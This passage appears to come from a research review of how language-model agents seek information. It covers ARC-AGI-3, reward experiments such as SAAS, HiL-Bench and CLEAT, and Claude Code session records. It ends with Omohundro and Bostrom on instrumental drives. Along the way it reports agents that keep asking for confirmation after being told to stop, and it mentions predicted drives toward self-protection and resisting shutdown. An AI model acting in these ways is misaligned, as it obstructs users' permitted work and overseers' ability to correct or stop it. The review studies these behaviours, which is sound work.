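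The score counts only actions in the game, not reasoning, notes or calculations, however long they take. Testing Astra on the 55 semi-private games at high effort with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An agent that thinks for a long time to avoid one exploratory action scores well, but this would waste money wherever actions cost little and computing is expensive.

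According to OpenAI, models also aren't told how the test is scored, including that actions count, and they can't see their score as they play. Like the unaided agents in Dong and colleagues' games, they have no known penalty for each action to take into account. Astra's low action counts therefore show that it understood the games quickly, but not that it compared the value of each experiment with the number of actions it took.

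Experimenting is also unusually safe and informative in these games. They are deterministic, so one try usually shows what an action does in a given situation. An agent that makes a fatal mistake can restart the level. A restart counts as an action but never sends the agent back to an earlier level (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026). Real environments are often noisy, and some mistakes in them are permanent. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in September but, at its lowest reasoning setting, did badly with the noisy measurements in *Explore or Confirm?*. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

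The agent gets the goal of winning from its prompt, but it has to discover what winning involves. That requires much more initiative than following an instruction to explore. Still, every fact it learns can help it finish the assigned game, so the task is enough to explain why it explores.

Researchers could still use the games to test whether agents use extra actions to learn things that are useful only later, because mechanics from early levels return in later ones. If an agent takes 20 actions instead of 10 on the first of five levels, where the human baseline is 10, its score for the game falls by 5 percentage points. If what it learns lets it complete the last level in 40 actions instead of 50, and the baseline there is 40, it gains 12 points. Researchers could look in the replays for agents that keep experimenting after they have worked out how to complete an early level, and check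 whether they do so more often when later levels remain. Such an agent would still be pursuing an assigned goal, but it would be accepting a lower score on the early level for knowledge it didn't yet need.

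## Training experiments: which rewards produce information-seeking

The experiments described so far tested finished models, and outsiders seldom know whether their developers rewarded only success at tasks or also information-seeking itself. In training experiments, researchers choose the reward and compare the model before and after training. They can therefore test whether an agent learns to seek information as a means to success, when only success at the task is rewarded, or learns to do so only when seeking is rewarded too.

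Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the actions in the better-than-average attempts more likely. If an agent checks a file's format in one of eight attempts, and only that attempt succeeds, training makes checking more likely. If the agent never checks, or if all eight attempts get the same score, it learns nothing about checking. Reward for success can therefore teach an agent to seek information only if it already does so occasionally and does better as a result.

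### Reward for success alone

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on tasks in the household, science and crafting environments where they had measured free exploration. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The agents became much better at the tasks but worse at exploring. Average coverage, the share of discoverable facts that an agent finds when it has no task, fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

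Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 9 steps on average instead of 50. Qwen3-4B's coverage barely changed in the household environment but fell by about half in the other two. In one household run, an agent trained only for success looked around a bedroom once and replied "done". It wrote in its notes on the room that it still needed to explore.

This doesn't prove that the agents lost the inclination to find out what they need. They always had a task during training, so they may have become worse at following an unfamiliar instruction to explore without one. They also had less reason to explore, because the rules of each environment stay the same across tasks. An agent can learn during training that it must open a drawer before looking inside, and it never has to discover this again.

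Ye and colleagues tested this by moving objects in the household to new places, closing containers that are normally open, and adding objects similar to the one the agent needed. The agent trained only on tasks then succeeded much less often, so it had relied at least partly on what it remembered.

### Adding a reward for exploration

The researchers then had the agent explore without a task once for every five task attempts, and rewarded each exploration according to its coverage. The table gives average success rates across the three environments, with and without a chance to explore before the task.

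| Model and training | Success, straight to the task | Success, exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, success only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, success only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

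Agents that spent a sixth of their training on exploration instead of the tasks still scored two or three points higher on the tasks, even when they didn't explore first. Exploring first added about two more points but took extra steps, and one agent spent 49 steps exploring a single bedroom.

The effect of adding exploration attempts to training depended on their ratio to task attempts. In the household environment, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 84.6% of tasks after training on success alone. Success was 90.5% with five task attempts for every exploration attempt, but 79.5% when that ratio was reversed.

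Ye and colleagues also examined failed runs in which agents had gone straight to the task. Information-seeking made up 1.0% of actions for the agent trained on success alone and 7.5% for the agent trained on both. The first agent also got stuck more, with repeats making up 63.4% of its actions, compared with 24.9% for the second. One of its runs ended with five consecutive commands to cool a mug, all given while it was in the wrong place. If none of the repeats sought information, information-seeking still made up a larger share of the second agent's remaining actions, at about 10% compared with 3% for the first.

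Nobody had told the agents to explore in these runs, so the habit of exploring, which the researchers had rewarded separately, carried over to ordinary tasks. But it carried over only within environments where the agent had practised. The two agents also failed at different tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

### Tasks with new hidden numbers each time

An agent can't rely on memory if the decisive facts change with every task. In September 2026, Shen, Fan and colleagues built 3,300 environments where the facts change this way, described in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. A program draws the numbers for a mathematical problem and solves it. A language model then turns the problem into a story with tools, and the agent has to act without seeing all the numbers.

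In one environment, the agent orders three components for a hardware warehouse over six days. It can see a forecast of demand, which may be wrong, or probe a component to learn its true demand for all six days. Its reward is

$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here *u* is the profit it makes, *u\** is the highest possible profit with every number known, and *u*<sub>0</sub> is the profit from a simple fixed policy. In the warehouse these last two are 45.01 and 22.74, so an agent that makes 40 earns a reward of 0.78.

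The agent gets this reward once, at the end, with no bonus for probing. But the fixed policy in such tasks relies on the forecasts and never probes, so an agent that does the same and plans no better earns nothing. The agent is also told that demand is hidden and that a probe reveals it, so it doesn't have to discover this itself, but it still has to learn when probing is useful.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on inventory, delivery-route and negotiation tasks. They then tested it on five kinds of problem, three of them new to it, in three forms.

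| Form of the problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers given, one written answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| All numbers given, many steps | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Some numbers hidden, many steps | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Hiding the numbers lowered the untrained model's score by only 0.027. The model mainly lacked the ability to plan and act over many steps, and most of its improvement came from learning to do so. Still, the trained model scored 93% as much with the numbers hidden as with them visible, so reward for success was probably enough to get it to find out most of what mattered.

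Two runs on a budgeting problem illustrate the change. The untrained model wrote that it needed to probe the items, but it probed only four of the eight before it began spending, and it scored 0. The trained model probed all eight before making a plan and scored 1.

### The paid-inspection example

In another task, the agent chooses one of 14 options. It can inspect an option to learn its value, but each inspection has its own fee. The agent's result is the value of the option it chooses minus all inspection fees.

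The untrained and trained models both chose an option worth 93.29, which both had found within their first few inspections. The untrained model inspected all 14 options, paid 134 and ended at −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, paid 27 and ended at 66.29. Its eight inspections cost about 3.4 each on average, and the six it skipped would have averaged almost 18. Since the model had already found an option worth 93.29, an inspection at that cost would need, for example, a 10% chance of revealing one worth more than 273 to be worthwhile. The trained model wrote that more inspections would reduce its net value unless it found something far better, which it thought unlikely.

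This is a good description of the value of information. Shen and colleagues didn't train the model on any task of this kind, so if training improved its decisions about when to stop inspecting, the improvement came from tasks about inventories, routes and negotiations. Training on this task would have been a simple explanation, because a reward net of fees teaches an agent to inspect only when it's worth the fee, without rewarding inspection itself.

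The average improvement was much smaller, with the model's mean score over 100 paid-inspection tasks rising from 0.310 to 0.376. A score of 0 matches the result of inspecting everything, as the untrained model did in the example, and a score of 1 matches a result that only hindsight could guarantee. The model can evidently stop at a sensible point, but training did not make it do so reliably. Shen and colleagues present the two runs as an illustration, and all their scores on the generated tasks come from one training run and one round of testing.

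The training also did little for requests that lack a necessary detail. The model's score on the missing-parameters part of a tool-use benchmark rose from 50.0% to 51.0%. When the researchers trained the same starting model on EnvScaler, another collection of tasks with a reward based only on the final result, that score fell to 38.5%. The two collections differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that rewarding results can improve or worsen this skill depending on the tasks.

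### When searching costs nothing

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first trained an agent with a search tool by rewarding only correct answers, and the agent learned to search more than it needed to. By the fiftieth training step, it searched in almost every run. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

Searching often helped and never lowered the reward, so by the standard of that reward the agent wasn't over-querying at all.

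To discourage unnecessary searches, Tang and colleagues deducted a fixed amount from the reward for every search. The agent also gave up searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the agent with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. An ideal agent would have dropped only the searches worth less than the deduction, but it seems to have been easier for this one to learn to stop searching in general.

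The SAAS training method estimates whether searching is useful for each question. The model attempts the question several times with the search tool and several times without it. If at least two attempts without the tool are correct, the model loses points for every search. If only attempts with the tool succeed, it loses points only for searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. In unclear cases there is no penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't gain by giving a wrong answer quickly. Training introduces the penalty only once accuracy has stopped improving.

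The comparison has to be repeated throughout training because the model keeps learning facts. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%.

The table compares SAAS with two earlier methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with results averaged over seven sets of questions. Search-R1 rewards only correct answers, and HiPRAG also penalises unnecessary search steps.

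| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

SAAS made 1.22 fewer searches per question than HiPRAG and was 1.1 points less accurate. It is therefore the better method if avoiding one search per question is worth more than about 0.9 points of accuracy. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS was more accurate (45.8% versus 43.6%) and made fewer searches (1.13 versus 1.89). When the penalty applied from the start of training, accuracy on that model dropped to 40.9%.

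Like the earlier counts of unnecessary searches, SAAS relies partly on hindsight. If the successful attempt with the fewest searches included a lucky guess, a more careful attempt loses points for a reasonable search. After training, the agent still searched on almost half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

### Paying for good questions

The creators of HiL-Bench rewarded questions directly. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks in each domain, databases and software, and tested it on 30 others. For a run with *h* questions that match a gap and *m* that are irrelevant or repeated, the reward is

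$$R = 0.3\,h - 0.1\,m + \frac{\text{gaps found}}{\text{gaps in the task}}.$$

This reward doesn't depend on completing the task. If a task has four gaps, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%. An agent that finds all four gaps with four questions earns 2.2, one that needs 16 questions earns 1.0, and one that never asks earns nothing.

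Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1, which combines the precision and recall of an agent's questions, by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also completed more tasks, so it used the answers, even though the training rewarded only its questions.

A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than from training in the same domain. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve on its own. That may be right, but a simpler habit would also explain the transfer. Every HiL-Bench task has several gaps, so a model that had only learned to ask several narrow questions each time would improve in both domains. Including tasks with no gaps would have distinguished the two explanations.

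The experiment shows that developers can teach a model to ask, but not whether the model would have learned this from being rewarded for success. That seems doubtful, because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. An untrained agent with a 20% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 0.16% of attempts, so almost every group of attempts would contain only failures and the agent would learn nothing from them. Rewarding each useful question avoids this problem.

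### Comparing the same conversation with and without a question

Another way around the problem is to make the agent try asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that pauses a training conversation and continues it in several ways. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it would have anyway. The simulated user wants the same thing in all of them. The value of the question is the average result with it minus the average result without it, after deducting any penalty the benchmark sets for interaction.

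For example, if an agent completes a booking in 40% of the continuations without a question and in 75% of those where it asks about the arrival deadline, that question is worth 0.35. A question about the user's favourite airline is worth nothing if both available flights are with the same airline. This measure is close to the value of information, but it uses the gain for this agent rather than for an ideal one, so a question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer.

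CLEAT uses the results to train both the agent and a small controller. The controller predicts the value of each possible question, and the agent asks the one with the highest predicted value if that value is positive. The table compares CLEAT with other ways of training Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Travel tasks with unstated preferences | Judging whether a request is complete | Requests with missing information |
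|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Success only | 42.3% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
| Reward for information gain | 43.8% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

Rewarding only success clearly improved the travel results but hardly changed the model's judgment of whether a request was complete. CLEAT also gives no bonus for asking, but it adds a fair comparison between asking and not asking, and with that comparison the agent learned much more from the same kind of reward. The model itself learned part of the skill, since it still scored 59.5% on the travel tasks without the controller. However, the users were simulated, and the controller could only choose from a fixed list of questions. Real conversations also can't be replayed to see what would have happened if the agent had not asked.

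The information-gain row uses a reward from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. The reward for a question increases with how much the answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. Not asking earns zero. In the paper's customer-service tests, the success rate was 15.4% with no questions. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B stepped in with questions 4.2 times per task and slightly lowered that rate. After training, it stepped in 1.3 times per task, and the success rate was 17.8%.

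Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user less forthcoming to get this result. A helpful user might explain the whole goal in reply to a vague question, which would earn the model a high reward for a question that took no skill. Any reward for information-seeking itself has this weakness, because an agent can earn the reward without asking anything the task requires.

### What decides the outcome

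Rewarding success had different effects on information-seeking in these experiments, and the differences between the training tasks explain why. It reduced exploration in Ye and colleagues' environments, made the search agent in SAAS look things up constantly, and barely affected Qwen3-4B's ability to recognise an incomplete request.

| Training | Did the decisive facts change between tasks? | Price of seeking | Reward for seeking itself | Effect |
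|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, success only | partly | none | no | less exploration |
| Ye and colleagues, both rewards | partly | none | yes | more information-seeking during tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | yes | mostly just a turn | no | found most hidden numbers, but still often overpaid for inspections |
| Tang and colleagues, success only | yes | none | no | searched almost always |
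| Tang and colleagues, SAAS | yes | points for excess searches | no | about one search per question |
| Trinh and colleagues | yes | 0.1 per wasted question | yes | better questions |

For rewards for success to teach an agent to seek information, the tasks must first depend on information that the agent isn't given and can't remember. Otherwise, the rewards teach it to act quickly. The agent must also sometimes look for the information by chance and succeed as a result. This is likely when one search can supply the answer, but unlikely when the agent has to ask four separate questions before it can succeed.

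The penalty for searching then affects how much the agent seeks. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to learn when to stop, but the failed flat penalty shows that adding one doesn't guarantee it will learn this well. Rewarding information-seeking directly is the most dependable way to increase it, but this also gives the agent a reason to seek when the task doesn't call for it.

No study has varied all three factors with the same model and tasks, so their relative importance is uncertain. The models were small (1.7 to 35 billion parameters) and the tasks were short. Half of the runs in Shen and colleagues' tests took 31 turns or fewer, and most of the search questions needed one or two searches.

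It's hard to predict how training with the same rewards would affect leading models. A more capable model will more often try a useful question or experiment unprompted, so rewarding success can reinforce that behavior. But it can also remember more about its training environments, which leaves it less to find out. Early mistakes do more harm in longer tasks, but it's also harder for training to identify which of several hundred actions led to success.

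## Records of deployed agents and real conversations

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and simulated most of the users. Records of real use show how often agents ask questions when people bring their own work. But nobody removed a known fact from these requests, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a question was needed.

### How often Claude Code asks

The largest record comes from Claude Code. Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. It divided the sessions into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Claude rated the complexity of each goal, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

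On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as complexity rose, but Claude's questions increased faster and were more common. Anthropic's text doesn't give the exact rates, but Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, puts them at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions on the most complex goals. If those figures are right, Claude asked nothing in about five out of six turns on the most complex goals, and it asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest.

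Anthropic thinks the rise suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns against overstating this. One reason for caution is that turns vary in length. An agent with a 1% chance of asking after any action would ask in about 8% of turns with eight actions and 15% of turns with 16, even if it had no sense of which tasks were hard. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. These averages are grouped by who made the decisions, not by how complex the goal was, so they show only that turn length is a possible explanation for the rise.

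Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which Claude studies the code and proposes a plan before changing anything, may also contribute to the higher rate of questions on complex goals. If people turn it on mainly for difficult work, questions will become more common on that work even if the model is no more inclined to ask. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and the records can't show what Claude would have done without the feature. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who may be more willing to discuss them.

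### What the questions were for

Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The five common reasons in the table make up 92% of the total.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | What it was seeking |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | usually the user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | information |
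| To request credentials or access | 12% | the means to act |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | permission |

Diagnostic questions and clarifications, which together account for 34% of stops, are clearly information-seeking. When an agent offers the user a choice between two designs, as it does in 35% of stops, it also learns something only the user knows, which is their preference. But the agent may be handing over a decision it could have made itself, so some of these stops may not be information-seeking.

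Requests for access or approval, at 23%, are not always attempts to learn something. An agent that asks for a password usually knows how it will use it. The answer to a request for approval can be informative, since a refusal would change what the agent does next, but the agent may ask only because a rule requires it.

The headline rate may include all these kinds of stop, because Anthropic's caption uses "Claude-initiated stops" and "clarification questions" interchangeably. If the rate does include them all, and if the shares in the table also hold for the most complex goals, Claude would have stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns on those goals. Diagnostic questions and clarifications together would account for about 5.6% of those turns.

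Claude sometimes lacked information it hadn't asked for, as users' reasons for interrupting it show. In 32% of interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections. Not all of these were cases where Claude should have asked a question, since a user may have been correcting an ordinary mistake or supplying a fact that Claude had no reason to suspect was missing.

### Asking more often and asking well

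An agent should ask more questions on harder tasks if they more often lack information that only the user can provide, but a higher rate doesn't show that it asks often enough. Suppose such information is missing in 5% of turns on simple tasks and 40% of turns on complex ones. An agent that asks in 7% of simple turns and 16% of complex turns asks more than twice as often on complex tasks. Yet some of its questions on simple tasks must be unnecessary, and on complex tasks it fails to ask in at least 60% of the turns where information is missing.

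The rate also doesn't show whether the agent asked about the right thing. On HiL-Bench, most of Claude Opus 4.6's questions about software didn't address any of the missing information. So Claude Code may choose its questions poorly even where it asks more of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The increase may also come from training, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. More questions on complex work may show that this training carried over to real use, but they don't show that Claude would have learned to ask without it.

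Researchers outside Anthropic describe the same kind of work less favourably. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The researchers conclude that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, while users interrupt in 4.5% of turns and push back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

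The two accounts can both be true. Questions in fewer than one turn in six may well count as rare, and Anthropic compares them only with interruptions, which are rarer still. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users pushed back after the agent had stopped about ten times as often as they interrupted it, so Anthropic's comparison leaves out most corrections. But many of those corrections concern faulty code, which no clarifying question would have prevented, so the pushback rate doesn't measure under-exploration either. The developers were also early adopters who chose to log their work, and they may be more demanding than most users.

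### Wrong guesses that users noticed

A log shows the questions an agent asked, but often not the guesses it made instead of asking. Some guesses become visible when the user objects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such objections in 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 extracted cases in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant, then checked each one against the conversation. This left 16,118 cases, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

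In 27% of these cases, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, the developer had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, an agent that was asked for pagination built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages with links between them.

These percentages imply that developers objected about 1,900 times, or once every 11 sessions, to an agent's wrong guess about an incomplete request. The figure is rough, because GPT-5.4's labels for the cause of a problem matched the experts' in only 72% of a sample. It also leaves out wrong guesses that developers missed or fixed without comment.

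It also doesn't count the guesses that were right. If an agent guesses correctly 95 times out of 100, asking every time would mean 95 unnecessary questions. The harm done by a wrong guess matters too. In about 90% of all cases, the developer lost effort or trust, but the agent did no irreversible damage to a system.

In the same records, some agents made the opposite error and kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, sometimes despite repeated objections. Tang, Chen and colleagues classify these cases as violations of an instruction rather than as misread requests. An agent can evidently ask for permission it doesn't need in one session and guess at an important requirement in another.

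Many of the choices an agent makes on its own are part of its job. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made probably include some wrong guesses about what the user wanted, but also decisions that users were happy to leave to it.

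### How instructions change the balance

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a predecessor of Claude Fable 5.2, advises developers on how to adjust the model's balance between gathering information and acting. According to Anthropic, the model can gather more context than routine work needs when its effort setting is high. Deep into a long session, it also occasionally asks for permission when it already has enough information to proceed. The guide doesn't give rates for either behavior.

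Anthropic suggests different instructions for different situations:

- When the model plans too much on an ambiguous task, the developer can tell it: "When you have enough information to act, act."
- When a user is available during long work, the model should pause only before a destructive or irreversible action, for a real change of scope, or for input that only the user can provide.
- When nobody is watching, the developer should tell the model that its questions will block the work, and that it should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request.
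- On the hardest tasks, the developer should have the model define the scope and ask clarifying questions before it starts.

The first instruction leaves the model to decide how much information is enough, so it helps only if the model can judge this. The second is closer to the value of information because it accounts for how much harm a mistake would do and who has the missing fact. The third tells the model that a question will delay the work and bring no answer, so a model that then stops asking is responding sensibly, and its low ask rate wouldn't show that it had become overconfident.

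The guide describes an optional tool for messaging the user mid-task, and warns that Claude Fable 5 rarely calls it unless instructed when to do so. The tool is for updates and replies rather than questions, but Codex's questions similarly depended on its instructions.

A change in ask rates over time is therefore hard to interpret, because a product's built-in instructions can change when its model doesn't. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracks these instructions across releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. For each release, the researchers installed the software, sent it a fixed prompt and captured the full request it passed to the model. Comparing these captures with ask rates from the same months would help show whether a rise followed new instructions or a new model.

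### Curious questions in ordinary conversations

Coding agents mostly ask about their current task. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, looked for broader questions in four public collections of conversations: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and OASST1. The first three contain conversations between people and language models, while in OASST1 volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

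The researchers call a question curious if it opens or deepens an inquiry. They distinguish six types, which ask about:

- missing knowledge that would improve understanding;
- causes and explanations;
- alternatives or wider implications;
- the user's own assumptions and reasoning;
- another person's point of view;
- what would happen if circumstances were different.

Questions that only help the assistant do the task or keep the conversation going don't count. These include requests for context or clarification, questions about format, and offers to continue. Two further categories cover questions that pry into private matters and questions that push the user towards an answer.

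A program extracted possible questions from the replies. GPT-5-mini then removed text that wasn't addressed to the user, such as dialogue in a story, and classified the rest. In a sample, human annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini 92% of the time on whether a question was curious.

| Collection | Possible questions | Addressed to the user | Curious, share of possible questions | Curious, share of those addressed to the user |
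|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 22.0% | 28.8% |

Borah and colleagues conclude that curious questions are rare, at 17% to 28% of all questions, but their total includes every possible question, even lines of fictional dialogue. Among questions addressed to the user, the share is 21% to 39%. The share for the human volunteers in OASST1 is within the models' range, so these figures don't show that models are less curious than people in the same role, though the collections differ too much for a close comparison.

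The context strongly affected what models asked. In WildChat, almost 70% of the questions that followed a user's argument or reasoning were curious. The share of curious questions also varied among models, from 20% for Llama 2 7B to 54% for GPT-4, but the models had different users and topics. The named models are old ones such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, so these results don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

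Borah and colleagues warn that they measure the curiosity that models express in conversation, and don't attribute an inner psychological state to the models. Their categories also don't match information-seeking. "What format should I use?" counts as non-curious even though the answer may determine what the model does next, so a model could ask exactly the right questions about a task and score zero. It could also score highly without learning anything it needs, because "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious even though its main purpose may be to make the user think.

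Users replied with curiosity more often after a model asked a curious question than after a model from the same family asked another kind of question on a similar topic. The difference was about 10 to 14 percentage points in the three collections with real models. The researchers don't claim that the curious questions caused this, because users who were already interested may have prompted those questions.

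In a study with 50 people in the United States, participants compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They most often preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. The researchers pooled the votes on 93 curious questions and counted a question as useful if it aroused curiosity, suited the moment and wasn't a burden. By that standard, 18 were clearly useful, 39 clearly weren't, and the votes on the other 36 were too divided to tell. In a small pilot, models asked more curious questions when explicitly instructed to, but Borah and colleagues caution that asking more of them doesn't necessarily make them more useful.

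## Whether the behaviour is evidence of a drive to acquire knowledge

The prediction that AI systems will seek knowledge predates language-model agents and rests on the argument that almost any goal requires knowledge. If that argument applies to present systems, their questions and searches could be early signs of a drive to acquire knowledge, but they could also have several more ordinary causes.

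### Why most goals favour knowledge

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to model and improve oneself, to protect one's goals and existence, and to acquire resources. Self-modelling and self-improvement both involve acquiring knowledge, though he doesn't list that as a separate drive. As Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a system that learns faster in its domain will perform better from then on. A system that can rewrite its own program also has reason to study itself first, because a careless change could alter its goals permanently.

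In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Better reasoning is one of these things, and Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has no interest in chemistry for its own sake, but it would benefit from learning chemistry if that led to better computers.

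The claim has many exceptions. Under the formula for the value of information, information that will never affect a decision has no value. Learning takes time, effort and storage, so an agent may do better by learning less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. An agent may even have reason to stay ignorant if its goals include not knowing certain facts or if ignorance helps it make a commitment. Bostrom is most confident that an agent has a very strong reason to improve its mind when its goals are almost unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence, which is an extreme case.

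Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them. On this view, an agent seeks knowledge because it recognises a reason to, and it should stop when the reason disappears. An agent that keeps searching after that is a poor example of what Bostrom predicts.

### From asking and searching to a drive

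To infer from present behaviour that agents are acquiring such a drive, one needs four claims:

1. Agents seek information, sometimes at a cost.
2. They do so because the information helps them reach a goal.
3. They also do so for the sake of goals beyond the current task.
4. These tendencies grow as models become more capable.

Agents do seek information, though unevenly. The best models on HiL-Bench now ask for most of the information they need, but leading models still rarely ask in *PersonaCUABench*.

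The evidence that agents seek information because it is useful is mixed. If they do, they should seek more when information is worth more. Zhou's planning agents were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that changed the best plan than facts that didn't, and Llama 3.1 8B asked more questions when its questions became less valuable. But the model that Shen and colleagues trained could stop paying for inspections at a sensible point, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up on a broken search tool sooner if the tool had never worked. Some models therefore respond to usefulness to some degree.

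Nothing so far supports the claim about goals beyond the current task. In ARC-AGI-3, what an agent learns on one level helps on later ones, but all the levels belong to one game that the agent has to win. Outside such games, most experiments ended with the task, so the agent had no later goal to prepare for.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores over 2026 shows that models have become much better at finding things out when given a goal that requires it, but not that they have become more inclined to do so on their own initiative.

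In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) urge similar caution about other behaviours that the thesis predicts, such as resisting shutdown. An agent may take the predicted action because its instructions were ambiguous or because it learned an association, so the action alone doesn't show that the agent had an instrumental reason. In one comparison, the agent has permission to take a shortcut in both versions of a task, but the shortcut is useful in only one. If an agent takes it equally often in both, usefulness doesn't explain its choice. None of their seven tasks concerns acquiring knowledge, but researchers could test an agent's questions and searches the same way.

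### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents sought information because they were instructed to. Codex asked roughly nine times as many questions when it was told that it would fail without asking, and the explorers that Ye and colleagues tested had a prompt describing them as curious. To rule this explanation out, researchers would remove every mention of asking or exploring, leave the tools in place, and check whether the agent still seeks information that is worth the effort of getting it.

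Training is harder to separate from a drive, because any drive a model has presumably comes from its training. If rewards for success taught an agent to give something up for knowledge whenever knowledge helps, the agent would have a drive that came from training. The alternative explanation is a habit, learned in training, of seeking knowledge whether or not it is useful. When Liu, Lin and colleagues deleted the task description, all five models they tested still took actions in some situations without first finding out the goal. If an agent can act sensibly without a goal, a sensible-looking search is weak evidence that it is pursuing one. The researchers also developed a training method that makes a model's responses depend more on the task, and it improved success on unfamiliar tasks. Unlike a drive, a habit should persist when researchers remove the goal or make the information useless,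 at least in familiar settings.

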